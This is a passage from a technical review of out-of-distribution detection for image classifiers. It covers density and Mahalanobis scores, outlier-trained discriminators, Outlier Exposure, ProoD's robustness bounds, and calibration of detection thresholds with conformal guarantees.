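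In their second experiment, they used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed the Mahalanobis score on only the principal components that best revealed a particular OOD collection, and AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the components that worked best for unseen ImageNet-style classes made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. A variance cutoff selects components without using the OOD data, so the engineer can't tell whether it keeps the useful ones.

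Other work describes the same weakness as a reliance on familiar features. In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed that detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reported experiments consistent with this "familiarity hypothesis". If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary car with a strange object on its roof could score as familiar because all the features of a car are still there. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that such detectors consistently miss anomalies made of features that the encoder does not capture well.

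Some of the lost information may survive until quite late in the network. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights in a trained classifier suppress features that would help separate known from unknown classes. They combine the features before and after this weighting, and report that both contribute to better detection. This method can recover features that the last layer suppresses only if earlier layers computed them.

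### Features from a separate encoder

Developers can also recover missing information by computing the score from a second network with broader training. This network is an encoder, which produces features without assigning classes. Two common choices are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and the DINO family, which Meta trained on large image collections without labels. The developers leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and fit only the score to their own ID data.

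The choice of encoder makes a large difference. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several frozen encoders and found that DINOv2 clearly outperformed the others with the nearest-neighbour score. CLIP failed on some tasks that required fine distinctions. Further training on the ID data made DINOv2 worse on three of four OOD collections. This fits the previous explanation, since training an encoder to separate a fixed set of classes may remove features useful for detection.

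Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested DINOv3, a newer version, with a Mahalanobis score that needs no class labels. It fits one Gaussian cloud to all the ID images together. They report these AUROCs for three sizes of encoder:

| ID images | OOD images | Small | Medium | Large |
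|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The last two rows are near-OOD tests. Larger encoders do much better on them, but even with the best encoder, an OOD image from SSB-hard scores higher than an ID image in about 13.5% of pairs. Barkley and colleagues also tried a much more elaborate score. Its average AUROC on these two tests differed from the Mahalanobis score's by 0.093 with the small encoder but only 0.005 with the large one, so a complicated score may add little for a developer with a strong encoder.

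Li and colleagues are less optimistic about scale. On unseen ImageNet-style classes, their oracle's error was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2 encoder, and the best practical scores did worse than the oracle. The two papers used different encoders and OOD collections, so their results don't directly conflict.

When the detector uses a separate general-purpose encoder, a low score means that the image is unusual in that encoder's features, regardless of the features the monitored network uses. The detector can therefore use information that the monitored network has discarded, but it may accept an image that causes a failure specific to that network. Running a second network also requires more computation. A separate encoder may help less with specialised images, such as those from an unusual medical scanner, if its training data included few of them.

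### Why high density need not mean familiar

The histogram and kernel scores treat a high density of ID features as a sign that an input is familiar. The Mahalanobis score does the same, because for Gaussian features it equals twice the log density plus a constant. Research on generative models, which learn the distribution of whole images, showed that high density can be a badly misleading sign of familiarity.

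In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that can compute a density for any image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Contrary to their expectations, Glow gave images of house numbers from SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way. When trained on house numbers, however, Glow did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

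A simple Gaussian shows how an input unlike the data can have a high density. If 3,072 independent values each have mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is 0, and e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample. But a random sample practically never comes close to that point, because probability is density multiplied by volume, and the region around the centre has almost no volume compared with the space further out. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the centre. A nearly uniform grey image could sit at the centre, with a higher density than any real sample, and still be completely unlike the data.

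Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect in one class of models to the averages and variances of the two image collections and to the shape of the learned density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, note that the models never generate the simple images they give such high densities. They explain that the density can be very high over a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. *Resultant* (2024) lists several other explanations, including image complexity and model design, and treats the question as unresolved.

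A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that density depends on how the data are described. Suppose the brightness x of images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If an engineer records y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2x). An image with brightness 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with brightness 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The images are the same, but the darker one now seems far more familiar when judged by density.

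Several proposed remedies compare the density with a second one that represents OOD images:

score = log p_ID(x) − log p_OOD(x)

Changing the description affects both terms equally, so this score stays the same. But nobody knows p_OOD. According to *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), researchers have replaced it with a model of image backgrounds, the output of a compression program, or a model of images in general. Using the ID density alone amounts to assuming that OOD images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, but real images are not distributed that way.

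*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compared each input with a stored bank of ID images and added more noise to inputs that were less similar. ID images then had higher densities than OOD images again. The method still worked when the generative model received noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the useful information came from the comparison with the stored images.

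The problem also affects densities of features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class in the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a plain one that ignores how the features vary. The Gaussians described the ID data less and less accurately, yet their detection of OOD images steadily improved. In a one-dimensional example from the same work, ID values have mean 0, OOD values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating smaller numbers as more familiar gives 0.92. The second score works better only because the OOD mean is higher than the ID mean, and it would fail if the OOD mean were lower.

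A discriminator with one threshold cannot reject an input for scoring too high. In the vehicle example, an image whose components all fell in their tallest bins would score 0, far above the real training image's −23.6, and the discriminator would accept it. Typicality tests try to prevent this by also flagging scores that are higher than usual for ID data. For generative models trained on CIFAR-10, Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.87 for such a test when the OOD images are house numbers, but only 0.55 when they are photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10.

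## Discriminators trained on examples of unfamiliar data

The scores described so far measure how well an image fits the ID data or the classifier trained on them. Engineers may use OOD images to set a threshold or tune a constant, as with ODIN, but the formula stays the same. A trained discriminator instead learns the score itself. Its developers collect or synthesize examples of OOD data, called auxiliary outliers, and train a network to distinguish them from ID images.

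This can reduce misses a great deal, but the result depends heavily on which outliers the developers choose.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

Suppose that half of the training examples are ID, with density p_in(x), and half are outliers, with density p_out(x). The discriminator's output D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is ID. The usual loss is −log D(x) for an ID example and −log(1 − D(x)) for an outlier. At a given x, the average loss is therefore proportional to

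−p_in(x) log D(x) − p_out(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_in(x)/D(x) = p_out(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best possible output is

D(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

An output of 0.9 means that ID examples are nine times as dense as outliers at x. It does not mean that x is common among ID examples, since both densities could be tiny. The log-odds make the comparison explicit:

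log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x)

Researchers proposed this same difference of log densities as a remedy for misleading densities. A discriminator estimates it directly, without modeling either density.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) also covers unequal numbers of ID and OOD examples. Changing the proportions adds a constant to the log-odds. This doesn't change the ranking of the images, AUROC or FPR95, but a fixed threshold such as D(x) = 0.5 then flags a different set of images.

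### An input far from both groups

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the outliers follow N(4,1). The log densities are −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, plus the same constant. Subtracting the second from the first gives log-odds of 8 − 4x.

| x | ID density | Outlier density | Log-odds | D(x) |
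|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.40 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00013 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| −10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 48 | 1 − 10⁻²¹ |

The point −10 lies ten standard deviations from the ID mean, so practically no ID example would fall there. The discriminator still gives it a probability of almost 1 of being ID, because an outlier would be even less likely to fall there. The point even scores higher than the centre of the ID data at 0. Raising the threshold can't help, because any threshold high enough to reject −10 would also reject practically all ID data.

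The discriminator has learned only that outliers lie to the right of the ID data. If the outliers instead had mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10, they would surround it. The log-odds at −10 would then be about −47, and the discriminator would reject that point.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers whose density is above zero for every possible input, so that D(x) is defined everywhere. The N(4,1) outliers satisfy this condition, so it is not enough to prevent the failure. The outliers must also be more common than ID data wherever the detector should reject an input.

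If a discriminator is trained against uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value, an ideal D(x) ranks images exactly as the in-distribution density p_in(x) does, because the noise has the same density everywhere. It therefore has the same problems as density scores.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise. It separated them perfectly, and its loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data. But its average AUROC on seven other OOD datasets was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Uniform noise almost never resembles a real picture, so the task was too easy for training to usefully limit the discriminator's scores on unfamiliar real pictures.

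### Real images as outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, uses a large and varied collection of real images. In its most successful form, the classifier has no separate discriminator. Training adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = (average of −log p_y over ID images) + λ · (average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k over outliers)

Here p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. With ten classes, an outlier that gets equal probabilities has a loss of 2.30. If one class gets 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15. After training, the detector uses the ordinary maximum softmax probability as its score.

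Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way, using almost nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. They report these FPR95 values:

| OOD images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 76.0% | 0.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.9% | 9.6% |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0.0% |
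| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.0% | 15.2% |

The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. Detection improved a lot on datasets that look very different from CIFAR-10 but only slightly on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, the outliers made detection slightly worse, raising the FPR95 from 80.6% to 84.6%.

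The CIFAR-10 network did much better on the same near-OOD test when the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, missing only 26.1% of CIFAR-100 images. But the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images also came from that collection, so even after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from the outliers, the remaining outliers came from the same source as the test images. Few safety engineers have outliers so closely matched to what their system will encounter. The collection's creators have also withdrawn it, after other researchers found offensive images in it.

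The same researchers also trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 and a narrow set of outliers, the house numbers from SVHN. It separated the two perfectly, but at a 95% acceptance rate it missed 96% of the classroom photographs and all the uniform noise. The softmax score of an ordinary classifier had missed 53% of the classroom photographs. Much as in the one-dimensional example, the discriminator accepted inputs that resembled neither group it was trained on.

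Training on varied outliers can still fail if an irrelevant detail distinguishes them from the ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the outliers were resized with a different method from the ID images, the discriminator learned to recognise the resizing. It reached 100% accuracy in training but did not detect new kinds of OOD images. Developers of a medical detector could have the same problem if all their outliers came from a different scanner than the ID images or had a different file format.

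Realistic outliers are hard to collect in safety work because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, some data for safety-critical systems may be too expensive or too dangerous to gather. Medicine is sometimes a better source of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin disease detector trained with labelled images of diseases outside the classifier's list as outliers. Its developers tested it on diseases that were neither on the list nor among the training outliers. Giving each outlier disease its own class worked much better than putting them all into a single class.

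### The discriminator of a generative adversarial network

When real outliers are scarce, a generative adversarial network (GAN) can supply artificial ones. Its generator learns to turn random numbers into images that its discriminator classifies as real ID images. After training, developers could discard the generator and use the discriminator's output as an OOD score.

The formula for D(x) explains why this often fails. The outlier density is now the density of the generated images, p_gen(x), which changes throughout training. Early on, the fakes may be so crude that the discriminator learns little from them. If the generator becomes perfect, p_gen(x) equals p_in(x), and the best possible output is 0.5 for every image, which makes the discriminator useless for OOD detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that GAN methods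 tend to be unstable when developers train them on ID data alone.

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, found that a GAN discriminator can work well if developers save copies throughout training and keep the one that best separates ID data from real outliers in a validation set. Neither the last copy nor the one with the lowest training error was a good choice.

The full method trains the discriminator on both real outliers and fakes, with a separate weight for each. Instead of images, it generates features of the kind found in the layer just before the classifier's logits. The discriminator takes up 2 MB, compared with about 14 MB for a version that works on pixels, and developers can add it to a finished classifier.

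In one set of tests, Kong and Ramanan divided each dataset's classes into known and unknown ones, such as the digits 0 to 5 and 6 to 9. They used a version called OpenGAN-0, which has no real outliers in its training data and uses them only to choose a copy. The table gives its AUROC alongside two simpler scores:

| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbour, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
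|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR | 0.757 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

The features make the largest difference on SVHN and TinyImageNet. The comparison slightly favours OpenGAN-0, because the two simpler scores need no outliers. Kong and Ramanan report that the choice of copy was fairly robust even when the validation outliers came from a different source than the test images. The method still needs real outliers, but fewer of them.

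### Outliers made from the training data

Other methods create outliers by altering ID images or their features. One of the simplest methods blends two training images. A half-and-half mixture of a cat and a truck belongs to neither class, so the network learns to give it a less confident prediction.

VOS, by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), creates outliers for object detectors. An ordinary photograph may contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects, so labelling whole images as ID or OOD is of little use. VOS therefore works on the features of individual objects:

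1. During training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes.
2. It draws random feature lists from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely ones as outliers.
3. It adds a binary loss that trains the network to separate real objects from these outliers, using a score based on energy.

The outliers lie around the edges of each class instead of all on one side, which should help with the problem in the one-dimensional example. But VOS depends on the Gaussian assumption, and Sun and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold for the classifier they tested. The outliers also consist only of features that the network already computes, so they cannot represent a difference that the network ignores.

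SAFE, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), adds an out-of-distribution detector to an already trained object detection network. It alters the training images slightly to disturb the network, then records how certain sensitive layers respond to each object. A small separate network learns to distinguish responses to the original images from those to the altered ones, using the same binary loss as any other discriminator. The method assumes that unfamiliar objects disturb these layers in a similar way to the altered images.

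Images with randomly changed pixels are a poor substitute for real OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from copies in which they had randomly changed 10% of the pixels. It detected uniform noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.55 for house numbers and 0.47 for CIFAR-100. This shows that a discriminator trained to detect altered images may still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. The result does not carry over directly to SAFE, which uses the internal features of a trained network and changes the images deliberately.

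Another approach searches for inputs on which a particular classifier is wrongly confident. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) presents a version called FIG. ("Discriminator" in the title means the classifier itself.) FIG looks for images whose class probabilities have low entropy, meaning that almost all the probability goes to one class. It uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image in a direction that lowers the entropy and adds a little random noise. Further training then teaches the classifier to spread its probability more evenly across the classes for these images.

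FIG resembles Hein and colleagues' search for noise that a network classifies with high confidence, but uses the results to correct the network. It needs neither real outliers nor a separately trained generator. One weakness is that ordinary ID images also have low entropy, so the definition alone does not exclude them from the outliers.

Image generators such as diffusion models can now produce outliers that look like real photographs. BOOD, by Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), takes ID features that lie close to the boundary between two classes, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the new features into pictures. Such pictures should be harder to tell from ID images than random noise is. However, a feature that leaves one known class may enter another, and the picture is then still ID. Training on such pictures as outliers would teach the detector to reject images that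 the classifier can handle. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier GAN that generated samples near the edge of the ID data.

### Words as outliers

Vision-language models such as CLIP can use words in place of outlier images. In CLIP, a picture of a dog has features similar to those of the word "dog". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, select thousands of words that are far in meaning from the ID classes. They call these negative labels. If s(x, w) is the similarity between an image and a word, and τ is a small constant, a simple form of their score is

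score = Σ_ID exp(s(x, w)/τ) / [Σ_ID exp(s(x, w)/τ) + Σ_neg exp(s(x, w)/τ)]

Suppose the only ID label is "cat", the only negative label is "jellyfish", and τ is 0.01. A picture with similarities of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.28 to "jellyfish" scores e²⁰/(e²⁰ + e²⁸), or about 0.0003. If the similarities were swapped, the score would be about 0.9997.

The score has the same form as D(x), with similarity to words in place of densities. The model does not need retraining, and adding a word takes far less work than collecting thousands of images. But the words cover only things that people can name and the model can recognise. An image that matches none of the words well can still score highly if "cat" is the closest match. Negative labels are also better at detecting changes in content than in appearance, since a badly blurred cat may still match "cat" better than any other word.

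### Different methods, similar quantities

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that many of these methods estimate combinations of two quantities. The first is p(i|x), the probability that the image is ID, which a binary discriminator estimates. The second is the largest value of p(y|x,i), the probability of the most likely class assuming that the image is ID. Writing m(x) for this second quantity, they identify three scores:

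- s₁ = p(i|x)
- s₂ = p(i|x) · m(x)
- s₃ = p(i|x) · [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

A plain binary discriminator uses s₁. A classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers can use either s₁, computed as 1 minus the probability of the background class, or s₂, the probability of the most likely ordinary class.

Outlier Exposure leads to s₃. For an image x, the training target is the correct class with probability p(i|x), and equal probabilities of 1/K for all classes otherwise. The loss is lowest when the output equals the average target:

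p(y|x) = p(i|x) · p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

Taking the largest class probability gives s₃.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a version of their energy score that uses outliers in training. It pushes the energy of ID images down towards one value and the energy of outliers up towards another. If these targets are −20 and −5, and an image is ID with probability 0.8, the best energy is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−5) = −17, which gives an energy score of 17. The score rises linearly with p(i|x), so it ranks images exactly as s₁ from a binary discriminator would.

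The table shows how the three scores differ for invented images and a classifier with ten classes:

| Image | p(i\|x) | m(x) | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID image | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| ID image that could be a cat or a dog | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OOD image unlike the outliers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| OOD image like the outliers | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

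In the third row, the discriminator fails, but s₂ and s₃ are low because the classifier is uncertain. The drawback is that both scores are also lower for an ambiguous ID image, as in the second row.

Although s₂ and s₃ usually agree, Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which only s₂ works. A classifier identifies the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half of its training photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The best prediction for that side is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure also trains the network to predict 1/K for them, so s₃ cannot separate the coins from the chips. With 20 countries, s₂ is about 0.05 for the common side of a coin and about 0 for a chip, because the discriminator identifies the chip as an outlier.

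### When a plain discriminator is enough

These equivalences hold for an ideal network with unlimited data. Real networks can learn the same quantity with different degrees of success, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods under nearly identical training conditions. These are FPR95 values for CIFAR-10, with OpenImages as outliers:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven collections |
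|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Separate binary discriminator, s₁ | 6.2% | 83.8% | 23.5% |
| Discriminator sharing layers with classifier, s₁ | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| The same network, s₂ | 8.6% | 58.8% | 16.0% |
| Background class, s₂ | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Energy with outliers, s₁ | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, s₃ | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |

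On average, a discriminator appears to be nearly as good as the more elaborate methods if it shares layers with the classifier, so that each can benefit from what the other learns. Over five combinations of ID data and outliers, the average FPR95 was 18.9% for the shared discriminator, 18.4% for its combination with the classifier through s₂, and 19.5% for Outlier Exposure.

The shared discriminator has a serious weakness on near-OOD images that the averages do not show. It missed 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, more than the ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Training on OpenImages outliers did little to help it distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Training on the closely related Tiny Images instead reduced its miss rate to 24.7%, slightly below the 26.1% for Outlier Exposure.

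A plain discriminator is a reasonable choice when the outliers closely resemble the OOD inputs expected in service. In one such test, the classifier recognised types of animal from ImageNet, and the outliers were ImageNet's other classes. The shared discriminator missed 10.1% of flower photographs, compared with 21.1% for Outlier Exposure. A discriminator can also learn from ID images without class labels, which helps when labelling is expensive. When future inputs are unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ with either a background class or a shared discriminator as the safest option.

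### ProoD and its proven bound

Outlier Exposure lowers a classifier's confidence on OOD images, but an attacker can raise it again by making tiny changes to the pixels. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined a classifier with a binary discriminator to limit how far such changes can raise the confidence. Their method is called ProoD. It computes each class probability as

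p(y|x) = p(i|x) · p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

This is the formula for the ideal output of Outlier Exposure, but ProoD builds it into the system. Since p(y|x,i) can never exceed 1, the confidence can never exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(i|x)

With ten classes and p(i|x) = 0.2, for example, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. Proving a bound for all small changes to an image therefore only requires finding the highest value that p(i|x) could reach under those changes, however large or complicated the classifier is.

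ProoD finds this value with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel of 0.50 becomes the range from 0.49 to 0.51. Each layer then computes the lowest and highest outputs that its input ranges allow. For example, if input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges tend to become too wide in deep networks, so the discriminator has only five layers.

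Training has three stages:

1. The discriminator learns from ID images and outliers. For each outlier, the loss uses the highest output that any allowed change could produce.
2. The developers add a constant Δ to the discriminator's log-odds. The first stage treats ID images and outliers as equally common, which makes p(i|x) low even for many ID images.
3. The developers freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with Outlier Exposure, using the combined output.

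Increasing the constant Δ improves detection of ordinary OOD images but weakens the guarantee. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A p(i|x) of 0.2 then becomes 0.83, and the bound on the confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

ProoD also addresses the growing confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative and the ReLU outputs they multiply are never negative, so the log-odds have a fixed maximum. This rules out a line such as 8 − 4x. As an input moves outwards, p(i|x) approaches 0 and every class probability approaches 1/K, provided that at least one of those ReLU outputs keeps growing. This condition held in every direction the researchers checked, including 100 found by searching for likely exceptions.

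They measured the guarantee with a worst-case AUROC, in which an attacker may change every OOD image within the allowed limit. The table gives the AUROC for unchanged images and the value that ProoD guarantees under any such attack:

| ID images | OOD images | Outlier Exposure, unchanged | ProoD, unchanged | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
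| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.583 |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet animals | Cars | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.657 |

ProoD performs similarly to Outlier Exposure on unchanged images and has almost the same classification accuracy. Attacks reduced the AUROC of Outlier Exposure to below 0.03 on all six tests, so ProoD's guarantees are a real improvement, but they are still weak. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the guaranteed AUROC was between 0.09 and 0.23, whereas random guessing would achieve 0.5.

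The guarantee is nearly useless at a practical threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD's guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate is at least 99.9% for each of the four OOD collections tested. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the images past the detector, so this limit is close to the true worst case. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on this measure.

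The proof also covers only small changes to a given image. It does not guarantee a low p(i|x) for a new kind of OOD image, so an unfamiliar object that the discriminator already mistakes for ID gets a high bound and a high score. ProoD therefore still needs suitable outliers, like every other trained discriminator.

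## Setting the threshold and what it guarantees

With enough ID images, an engineer can choose a threshold that limits the false alarm rate for any score, even a poor one. Limiting the miss rate requires examples of the OOD inputs that the system will encounter.

### Three ways to choose a threshold

The MathWorks function can work from ID images, OOD images or both:

- With a "true positive goal", the engineer chooses the share of ID images that the detector should accept. The default is 95%.
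- With a "false positive goal", the engineer chooses the largest share of OOD images that it may accept. The default is 5%.
- With both kinds of image and no stated goal, the function maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged.

Each goal sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores, where the q-th percentile is the value with q% of the scores at or below it. Accepting 95% of ID images leaves 5% of their scores at or below the threshold, so the threshold is the 5th percentile of the ID scores. Accepting only 5% of OOD images leaves 95% of their scores at or below the threshold, so the threshold is the 95th percentile of the OOD scores.

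The documentation is inconsistent about the OOD case. For a false positive goal of p, it describes the threshold as the "100p-th percentile" of the OOD scores. With p = 0.05, this would be the 5th percentile, and the discriminator would accept 95% of the OOD images. But the documentation also defines the goal as the largest proportion of OOD data that the discriminator may accept, so the percentile wording is probably a mistake. An engineer can check by counting how many OOD images the discriminator accepts.

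The table shows each setting applied to the ten invented X-ray scores from the first section. The goals are 80% and 20% because there are only five images of each kind.

| Setting | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80% of ID images | 0.52 | 20% | 60% |
| Accept at most 20% of OOD images | 0.66 | 20% | 20% |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 20% | 20% |
| Best balanced accuracy (tie) | 0.85 | 40% | 0% |

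The last two rows have the same balanced accuracy, 0.80, because the measure gives both rates equal weight. A clinic that must not miss anything would prefer 0.85, and one with few radiologists might prefer 0.66. Balanced accuracy also does not account for how often OOD inputs occur or limit either rate.

### Why the calibration images must be new

Several of the MathWorks examples use the network's training images to set the threshold. A network usually fits those images better than new ones, so they tend to score higher, and a threshold that flags 5% of them will probably flag more than 5% of new in-distribution images.

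*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the gap in 96 settings with image, text and document data. When thresholds were set on training data for a false alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate on new ID data was 19.4%. When they were set on held-out data from the same source as the test data, it was 10.0%. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the exact figures need confirmation, but a higher false alarm rate is expected when thresholds are set on training data.

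The remedy is to set the threshold on a calibration set of ID images that the developers keep out of training and use for nothing else. They must finish the network and the score first. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that recalculates its threshold during training, but it claims a statistical guarantee only for a final calibration after the model is fixed. The developers then need a third set of images to test the threshold, because they chose it to make the false alarm rate on the calibration images match the goal, as happened with the vehicle detector.

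For the "hbos" and "kde" methods, the function accepts only one set of ID images and uses it both to build the histograms or density curves and to set a true-positive threshold. To avoid this reuse, an engineer can score a separate calibration set with MathWorks' *distributionScores* function and choose the threshold by hand.

### What a calibration set guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to the output of any model. For a detector, the rule is to sort the n calibration scores and flag every input that scores at or below the k-th smallest. If a new ID image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the detector flags it with probability

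k / (n + 1)

To prove this, we sort the new score together with the n calibration scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to occupy each of the n + 1 positions. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it occupies one of the lowest k positions, which has probability k/(n + 1). With 999 calibration images and k = 50, this probability is 5%.

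The proof does not depend on the network or the quality of the score, so even a detector that gave every image a random number would have the guaranteed false alarm rate. With n calibration images, the lowest rate available is 1/(n + 1), at k = 1, so a rate of 5% needs at least 19 images and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rule to set a robot's OOD threshold, with the scores reversed so that high values are unusual.

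Ties can break the guarantee. Suppose 100 of 999 calibration images get a histogram score of minus infinity. The threshold, which is the 50th smallest score, is then also minus infinity. The detector flags every image with that score, which is about 10% of new ID images instead of 5%.

The figure k/(n + 1) is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one, since an "unlucky" set can give too many false alarms for as long as the system uses it. For independent images, the false alarm rate given one particular set follows a Beta distribution, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains. In the notation used here, it is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). For a target of 5%, this gives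 the following ranges:

| Calibration images | k | Range containing the true rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |

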